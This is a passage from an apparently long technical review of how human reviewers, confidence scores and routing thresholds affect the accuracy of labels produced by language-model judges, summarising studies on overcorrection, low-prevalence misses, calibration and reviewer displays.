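The break-even point for these reviewers is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. They improve a judge's labels if its error rate is above this and worsen them if it is below. The next table gives the break-even point for other reviewers. The miss rate in the right-hand column is close to the one for the rule mistake in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

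| Correct labels changed | Break-even if reviewers miss 30% of errors | Break-even if reviewers miss 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

A small overcorrection rate matters a great deal when the judge is accurate, because the reviewer then sees many correct labels and could wrongly change any of them. Over-reliance alone cannot make the labels worse than the judge's.

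Beck and colleagues' results give a rough break-even point for real reviewers. If the four scored errors were one of each type (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately), reviewers missed about a third of them. Their overall accuracy of 67% then implies that they also rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. At those rates, reviewers would improve the labels only if the judge was wrong on more than about 33% of items. This estimate is too pessimistic for most projects because it relies on only three correct suggestions, one of which was unusually confusing. Still, it suggests that a project should measure its reviewers' overcorrection rate instead of assuming it is close to zero.

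The formula counts every error equally. If a wrong "harmless" label on a violent threat is far more serious than a wrong "harmful" label on a joke, review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors. In that case, the project should calculate separate rates for the two labels and weight them by how serious each kind of error is.

#### Doctors listening to heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which review first made results worse and later made them better. In the study, 48 medical professionals, over a third of them final-year students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then lowered it to 60%, 50% and finally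 0%.

When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right only 81% of the time. To do this badly, they must have rejected at least 9% of the correct advice, even if they followed all the wrong advice. As the AI got worse, they did better than it, but worse than participants who classified the same recordings before seeing its advice. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, they were right on 58% of recordings, so they ended up agreeing with the AI on the other 42%.

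Schlicker and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate. Only one in eight reported noticing its accuracy decline before the researchers asked about it directly, and participants lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. The accuracy fell in the same order for every participant, and the last block also paired sounds with the wrong images, so tiredness or confusion may explain some of the results.

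### When errors are rare

The calculation above uses a fixed undercorrection rate, but people probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

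Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening. With these included, about 1% of cases contained cancer, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12%.

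The radiologists also knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. But they presumably took at least as much care with patients they believed were real, so lower motivation is an unlikely explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar results for airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

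False alarms instead fell, from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although this difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues interpret the pattern as a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong label may likewise want more evidence before deciding that the next one is wrong. Undercorrection would then rise, and overcorrection might fall.

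When errors are rare, a reviewer may become more reluctant to change labels, which can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of items. A reviewer who misses 30% of those errors and changes 5% of correct labels leaves an error rate of 5.5%. A more cautious reviewer who misses 60% of the errors but changes only 2% of correct labels leaves about 3.2%, which is still worse than leaving the judge's labels alone. Twice as many of the judge's own mistakes also survive, and those are more likely to be systematic than the reviewer's.

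Missing more rare errors can also be a sensible use of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks an AI's draft for *V* minutes. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before, so the person should stop when another minute costs more than it is likely to save. Checking is not worthwhile at all if the draft's chance of containing an error is below

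*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

where *c* is the cost of an error that gets through and *R* the cost of repairing one that the person finds, both in minutes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it costs 600. The threshold is then about 0.85%. Above it, a person who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time always lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. That is only 8.5% of the errors if one draft in ten contains one, but 42% if one in fifty does. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the final result more accurate until checking stops being worthwhile.

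A wrong row in a large dataset usually wastes far less than ten hours of work. If it wastes five minutes, and checking a row and repairing an error each take half a minute, checking saves time only when more than about 11% of rows are wrong. This calculation leaves out the correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones, which would make checking less worthwhile.

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers that checked AI-written company briefs, each containing nine figures. A reviewer given the true error rate let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. This shows that a language model can check less when given a false accuracy claim, but it doesn't show how a person would respond.

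No published experiment appears to vary how rare a language model's labelling errors are and measure how many of them people catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of errors people saw, but measured how much they wanted to use the tool afterwards. Older research on automation comes closer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

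The rarity of errors therefore probably affects people who check a judge's labels too, but the size of the effect is unknown. Overcorrection might be a larger problem in labelling than in visual search. A mammogram either contains a visible cancer or doesn't, but a reviewer who expects an essay's score to be wrong can nearly always find an argument for changing it.

### Is it reasonable to defer to a better judge?

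If a judge is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer may do best to accept its labels. The largest reviews of the evidence partly support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

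The effect size *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner (*g* = −0.54), but beat both when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate. When people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. When they classified pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A project therefore can't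 decide whether to use reviewers from the judge's error rate alone.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies measured the AI alone. The study was itself a large labelling project with a small human check, since AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

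Clinical research with a language model fits the pattern, though less clearly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians averaged 75% on diagnostic cases with ordinary resources and 82% to 85% with a customised GPT model. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

People can also rely too little on good systems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic automation in which people relied more on more reliable systems, but by less than the extra reliability justified. This matches the heart-sound experiment, where participants overruled an AI that was right nine times out of ten. When a judge is very accurate, reviewers may therefore do more damage by changing correct labels than by missing errors.

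These results are a good reason not to have people who are worse at the task than the judge review every label, but a weaker reason to tell reviewers to defer to it. A reviewer who accepts every label still has to go through each item, yet produces the same dataset as the judge alone. The labels will also appear to have been checked by a human, so later users may trust them more than they should.

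Averages can also hide the cases where a reviewer is useful. A judge might be right on 95% of social media posts overall but on only 60% of those in a local dialect. A reviewer who speaks the dialect should override the judge more often on those posts, even if the judge is better on everything else. The 2024 meta-analysis found very large differences between experiments, and most of that variation remained unexplained, so its average is a poor prediction for any particular project.

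*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) shows that people can improve on AI answers even when they are much less accurate than the AI. People who alone could answer only slightly more than a third of quiz questions worked with two AI systems at a time. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. People kept an answer that differed from both AIs' answers in only 7.7% of cases, so they probably contributed mostly by choosing between the AIs, which a reviewer shown only one suggested label cannot do.

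Practice with feedback may help people learn when to defer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they worked in only ten. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in the experiments with feedback, by about a third of a standard deviation. This evidence is tentative, because no experiment varied the feedback and the uncertainty range for the difference barely includes zero.

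Berger and colleagues conclude that the meta-analysis was too pessimistic about what people and AI can do together. But experiments without feedback may better reflect labelling, since a reviewer who accepts a wrong label usually never finds out. A project could provide feedback by giving reviewers a practice set with reference labels. Their answers would also show how many errors they miss and how many correct labels they change. The project could use these results to calculate the break-even point and compare it with the judge's error rate before paying for thousands of reviews.

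## Sending only low-confidence items to people

Routing is meant to send people only the items the judge probably got wrong. A judge that mislabels 5% of items overall might mislabel 25% of the ones it is least sure about. Reviewers with a break-even point of 6.7%, like those in the earlier example, would make the labels worse if they reviewed every item but better if they reviewed only the uncertain ones. Routing works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

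### Measuring calibration

To test a confidence score, a project needs items with reference labels. It sorts the judge's labels into bands by confidence, then compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. These made-up figures are for 1,000 labels with two options:

| Confidence band | Labels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
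| 70–89% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of labels. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10, or 9.5 points. The Brier score, which *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also defines, is another measure. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a wrong label contributes 0.81 and a correct one 0.01.

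Sending only low-confidence items to people works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A judge that is right on 80% of items and gives every label 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which items to send. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct label has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation. If reference labels show that labels given 96% confidence are right only 86% of the time, the project can set its threshold accordingly.

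### Four ways to estimate confidence

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so if a judge has to answer A or B, the probability of the letter it chose can serve as its confidence. This needs no extra calls, but the provider has to make the probabilities available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never done so for Claude, that Google stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provides them only in some configurations.

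The probabilities may also be of little use for finding wrong verdicts. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source texts and return its verdicts in a structured format. On three public benchmarks, more than 99% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. On one of them, a fact-checking test called FEVER, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999, and the AUROC was 0.52. The same signal worked much better on some of the researchers' own data, with an AUROC of 0.91 on one question, so teams should test it on their own task.

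A project can ask any judge to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but models tend to overstate it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports that GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had a calibration error of 21.5 points on chatbot answers and an AUROC of 0.55. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined the same problem in 14 models.

Hsiao tested newer judges on whether texts were faithful to their sources. With an ordinary prompt, the calibration error of five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was 9 to 13 points. It fell to between 3 and 11 points when Hsiao added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. Newer models weren't reliably better calibrated. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4's error was 12.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the much older GPT-4o.

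Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities on the leading models. But the direct comparison covered only four OpenAI models and measured how closely the scores tracked human ratings of summaries, so it doesn't show which signal is better at picking out errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly on the other, so each needs its own test.

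To score confidence by vote share, the project runs the judge several times and takes the share of runs that gave the most common label. This needs some randomness between runs, which users of some newer reasoning models can't control. With two options and five runs, the only possible scores are 60%, 80% and 100%. A judge that makes the same mistake every time also gets 100%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a related method that compared five lines of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.65 on summaries and 0.58 on FEVER, which is poor for a method that costs five times as much.

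In a method called simulated annotators, Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few examples of one person's past choices and asked it to predict that person's next choice. They did this for five people, with five examples each, and averaged the probabilities. The method therefore needs labelled examples, token probabilities and five calls per item. On summaries of online posts, it reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 19.6 points to 3.9, but raised its AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.76.

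Most of the method's benefit seems to come from averaging over varied prompts and only a little from imitating particular people, so its name may overstate the role of imitation. When Jung and colleagues replaced the people's choices in the examples with random ones, the calibration error still fell to 7.9 points, which is about three quarters of the full improvement. On chatbot answers, random choices produced about 85% of the full improvement.

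### "Trust or Escalate" step by step

Jung and colleagues also designed a procedure for choosing the threshold, which works with any reasonable confidence score:

1. Choose the tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and the tolerated chance of missing that target, δ. Both might be 10%.
2. Have people label a calibration set. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the judge's disagreements with people on the calibration items above it, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
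4. Lower the threshold in small steps for as long as the upper limit stays at or below α, and keep the last value that passes.
5. On new items, accept the labels that reach the threshold. Pass the rest to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold, and abstain if no judge is confident enough. A person can then label those items.

The upper limit in step 3 allows for luck. If the judge disagreed with people on *k* of *n* calibration items above the threshold, the limit is the largest true rate *R* for which

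P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ

Suppose 200 calibration items are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, which is under the target, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, there are 300 items and 27 disagreements, or 9%. That rate is still under the target, but its upper limit of about 11.5% is over it, so the procedure stops and keeps the earlier threshold.

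Strict targets need many labels. To certify at most 1% disagreement with δ at 10%, a project needs at least 230 confident calibration labels with no disagreements.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then satisfies

P(judge agrees with people | judge accepts the item) ≥ 1 − α

A chain of several judges has the same guarantee, because the procedure divides δ among them. The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items are random draws from the same source. It covers only agreement with the majority of annotators, who can be wrong. It is also an average over all accepted items, so disagreement can be much higher on a small group of them.

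Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. For comparison, they also used GPT-4's token probability without adjustment, for example accepting every label with a probability above 0.9 when the target was 90%.

| Data | Target agreement | Items accepted by the chain | Splits where the chain met the target | Splits where GPT-4 at face value met it |
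|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 56% | 91% | 42% |
| Chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 43% | 90% | 2% |

The guarantee held, but the chain left between 37% and 57% of the items for people. In the illustrative budget earlier, routing was cheaper than full review only if fewer than 20% of items went to people. A lower target reduces the share left for people considerably. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. With a target of 80%, a cheap version of the chain accepted 78% of the pairs for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

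Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the share of accepted Chatbot Arena pairs from 61% to 63%, but cost more than four times as much.

The pairs the chain did not accept were harder for people too. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. A project that sends such pairs to a single person may therefore get rather unreliable labels.

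### Later tests and variations

To keep position bias from distorting the confidence score, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages its probabilities. If the judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, and the item is correctly scored as uncertain. With a target of 10% errors, the error rate among accepted labels averaged 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee is weaker than Jung and colleagues' because it holds on average over calibration sets, so an individual project could exceed the target.

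*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges. One model might need a threshold of 0.05 and another 0.20, so with a single threshold the first model almost never got to vote. Cheng and colleagues solved this by giving each model its own threshold, then raising or lowering all the thresholds together. Their guarantee limits wrong accepted labels as a share of all items, including those the judges don't accept. If the judges accept half the items, a 10% limit allows up to a fifth of the accepted labels to be wrong.

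*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the idea by giving uncertain items a second kind of evaluation before the judge abstains. This lets the judge accept more of them, and the error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the idea to choices between more than two answers.

Badshah's and Cheng's teams both used fairly old open-weight judges, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Both methods also need token probabilities, which providers of leading commercial models increasingly withhold. There appears to be no comparable test on the strongest judges of 2026. Jung and colleagues' threshold procedure could use a judge's stated confidence instead of token probabilities, but if that score doesn't separate correct labels from incorrect ones well, most items will go to people.

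### Four models rating search clarifications

*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) compared confidence across models. It used the clarifying questions, each with a few clickable options, that Bing shows when a search is ambiguous. Crowd workers had already rated these questions from 1 to 5 in five ways, including overall preference and how well the options covered the topic. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Command R+ and Mistral 7B each gave a rating and a stated confidence.

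The workflow accepted the models' majority rating if their average confidence was high enough and the standard deviation of their four confidence figures was low enough. Otherwise, it sent the item to a person. Tavakoli and Zamani chose both thresholds on a 10% sample, aiming for the least human work that kept agreement with the crowd above 0.7 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). For preference ratings, they required an average confidence of at least 90% and a standard deviation of at most 14 points.

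Sending only low-confidence items to people reduced human labelling by 45% for preference and by 24% to 30% for the other four ratings. The savings were about 22% to 41% after counting the work of labelling the sample. Agreement with the crowd was between 0.76 and 0.85, far above any single model's.

Much of that agreement resulted from the study's design. No live reviewers took part, and each item sent to "a person" received the crowd's existing rating, which was also the reference label, so these items always matched it. For preference, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differed from the reference, and all 239 must be among the roughly 465 that the workflow accepted automatically. About half of the accepted ratings were therefore wrong, mostly by one point, although the models' average confidence was at least 90%. The same calculation gives error rates of 53% to 71% for the other four ratings.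 People can reasonably differ by a point on such scales, but these results don't support accepting the models' ratings unchecked.

The second signal also misses some disagreements, because it measures whether the models are equally confident rather than whether they give the same rating. If they gave ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with 95% confidence, the standard deviation of their confidence would be zero and the item would pass. Comparing the ratings would be more useful, but it would miss errors the models share, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes.

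### Errors that no person sees

In the calibration table above, sending every label below 90% confidence to people would catch 105 of the judge's 203 errors. The other 98 would enter the dataset without human review, so better reviewers wouldn't help.

A better confidence score reduces the problem. Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed had judges check a text claim by claim, then measured how well the reasoning steps supported the verdict. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the skills mentioned in 369 generated texts were relevant, and got about 43 wrong. The method flagged 82 of the verdicts, including about 34 of the wrong ones. If people labelled the flagged items correctly, accuracy would rise from 88% to nearly 98%. On the three kinds of factual check they report, the method flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts and missed 12% to 29% of the errors. They appear to have chosen the flagging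 threshold that worked best on these same items, so results in a live project would probably be somewhat worse.

The errors that routing missed are probably not random. On FEVER, 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors came with reasoning that largely supported the wrong verdict, often because the model had misread the evidence. A judge that misreads a certain kind of evidence will do so confidently every time, so routing only low-confidence items to people tends to leave systematic errors in the dataset.

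With an open-weight judge, a project can also examine the model's internal activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram used their probe of these activations to flag verdicts that were likely to be wrong. The probe outperformed the verdict most on benchmarks where answer length was a strong clue to the human label. It did not outperform the verdict on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

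Whichever score a project uses, it can learn how many confident errors remain only by having people label some of the accepted items too.

### Old thresholds on new data

Jung and colleagues tested how the chain performs when new items differ from the calibration set, by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The chain still met its target in more than 90% of trials, though with a target of 85% it accepted 55% of the items instead of 63%. This is encouraging, but both groups' answers came from Chatbot Arena, so the change was fairly mild.

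Larger changes in the data can do more damage. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Judges that had done well on ordinary examples often performed close to chance on answers produced by deliberate attacks on the chatbot. Moving the threshold didn't help, because the judges' scores no longer separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Confidence scores can also become less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested question answering rather than judging, a confidence score based on repeated samples had a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2.

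A confidence threshold chosen on calibration data can fail on live data even if the judge behaves the same way on both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the reliability of a label depends on how common each true label is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless ones. If half the calibration posts are harmful, its "harmful" labels are right 90% of the time. If only 5% of live posts are harmful, they are right about 32% of the time (0.045 / 0.14). Projects can easily create this mismatch, since they often add harmful posts to a calibration set to have enough to study.

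*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes a separate confidence threshold for each known type of data, and a more cautious threshold when items are unfamiliar or a monitor detects that the incoming data have changed. A simpler precaution is to label a fresh calibration set whenever the source of the items, the prompt or the judge model changes.

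## Showing reviewers the judge's confidence, reasons or evidence

People running a labelling project must decide how much of the judge's output to show reviewers. Besides a label, the judge may produce a confidence score, an explanation or a list of sources. Any of these could help a reviewer find a mistake or persuade them to accept one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a real language model as the judge. They sent the items it was least certain about to people and varied how much of its work those people saw.

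### The routing step

The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote was the reference label.

The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what the quotes meant for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and kept the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

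The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers who checked the same sentences without its help were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right on 60.5% and the crowd's majority vote was right on 71.3%.

These figures imply that the judge was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences. Its overall accuracy when working alone is

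(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.605) / 1,918 = 87.7%

If people label the 280 uncertain sentences instead, it becomes

(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 = 89.3%

The improvement is statistically significant but amounts to only about 30 sentences. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, each extra correct label took roughly 50 human ratings. Using a single rater per sentence would take fewer ratings but be less accurate. In a later round, individuals working alone were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, which would bring overall accuracy to about 88.7%.

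About 125 of the roughly 205 errors left after routing were in labels the judge had given with higher confidence, so no person would have seen them. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new data, although several other thresholds also worked.

### What ten groups of fact-checkers saw

Jain and colleagues then recruited ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group saw none of the judge's output, eight saw different parts of it, and the tenth saw a "debate" of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could do their own research online, and everyone who saw the judge's output also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

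The table shows how often individuals in six of the groups were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from people working alone.

| What people saw | Judge right | Judge wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
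| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than alone | Worse than alone | No clear change |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row, since the judge was right on 60.5% of these sentences (0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% = 69.8%).

Quoted evidence was the only display that helped when the judge was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may be useful even when the judge draws the wrong conclusion from them. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict clearly over-relied on the judge. They were wrong on about 55% of the sentences the judge got wrong, compared with 38.5% for people working alone.

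People also relied too much on the verdict when it came with a confidence score. All 280 sentences had low scores, and the display described even 65% as "low". Showing a low score next to a verdict therefore did not make people sceptical enough.

The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict when the judge is wrong is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of evidence is less certain (p = 0.023), because the researchers compared nine displays with working alone. Even if no display had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one appearing to have one. Evidence was also significantly better than only two other displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence.

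Showing reviewers only the judge's verdict did not significantly reduce their accuracy on items the judge got wrong. But for at least one of the displays with no significant effect, the estimated drop in accuracy was almost as large as for a verdict shown with the judge's confidence. The study is therefore weak evidence that showing the verdict alone is safe.

The debate seems to have had little influence in either direction. It contained about twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and a better debate might have more influence.

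They also offered some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they were at least 80% accurate. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much. People took longer per sentence with every kind of help than with none, and longest with search results alone.

### The best result, and what practice changed

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining these labels with the judge's labels on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

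However, the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped. The 89.3% came from the first round of unaided raters, while the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A third round supports this explanation. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. With routing, their majority vote brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, even though each sentence had fewer ratings than before. Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%.

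Seeing evidence no longer helped these more practised raters. Overall accuracy was 90.5% with it and almost the same without it. On the uncertain sentences, people who saw the judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people working alone, a statistically significant difference. People who saw the reasoning and verdict without the confidence score did not do significantly worse than people working alone.

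A display could help reviewers while they are learning the task and hinder them once they know it, so a project that tests a display on new reviewers may need to test it again a few months later.

#### Would the same display be best for every item?

The comparison of nine displays covered only items on which the judge was unsure. This matters because the best display depends on how often the judge is wrong. Compared with seeing the reasoning and verdict, people who saw only evidence did about 19 percentage points better on the judge's mistakes and about 7 points worse on its correct labels. If *e* is the judge's error rate, evidence alone is the better display when

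19 × *e* > 7 × (1 − *e*)

Showing the verdict makes labels less accurate when the judge is wrong on more than about a quarter of the items. The judge was wrong on 39.5% of the uncertain sentences but only 12.3% of all the sentences. If people's rates stayed the same, showing the verdict would make labels more accurate across the whole dataset, but it would also let more of the judge's mistakes through.

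This is only a rough calculation, because the rates would probably change on easier items. But Jain and colleagues found that some displays worked better than showing evidence when the judge was more confident. In the third round, they tested three displays on all 1,918 sentences, and people with help did better than people without it but worse than the judge alone. The study gives a good reason to hide the verdict on uncertain items, but it doesn't settle how a confidence display affects people who see the full range of scores.

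### Does a confidence score help?

A confidence score that is good enough for routing helps reviewers only if they know how to interpret it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, created nearly ideal conditions for learning this, using a simulated AI and 200 people. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI thought was most common and how confident it was, and decided whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. After every answer, participants found out whether they had been correct.

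Participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. They also learned to discount an overconfident AI, improving from 55% to 87%. They did worse when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people in this group never learned the pattern well.

This shows that people can learn to use a confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, if it separates right answers from wrong ones. The simulated scores separated them far better than most real scores do. Someone who interpreted the simulated scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. In Jung and colleagues' tests on chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. Reviewers also seldom get immediate feedback.

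In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested real confidence scores, with less encouraging results. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. People who saw the model's own overall confidence score for each answer were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for people who saw no score. The difference was not statistically significant, so the score may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

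More detailed displays did no better. Highlighting the words the model was unsure about raised agreement with its answers from 67% to 73% without improving accuracy. Showing a score for each step of the argument made people less likely to click on links or search the web. Reviewers may rely on a detailed account of the model's doubts instead of checking for themselves.

People respond to a confidence score even when it doesn't predict whether the model's verdict is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use a real model's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right equally often at high and low confidence. Participants still used 63% of the high-confidence verdicts and 47% of the low-confidence ones. They also had access to the underlying evidence, and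 they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, but the confidence score could not have helped them tell the two apart.

#### What people think confidence means

Reviewers may also disagree about what a score measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reviewer who reads a score this way will check least when the judge is most confident, and will miss the judge's high-confidence errors, which routing also misses.

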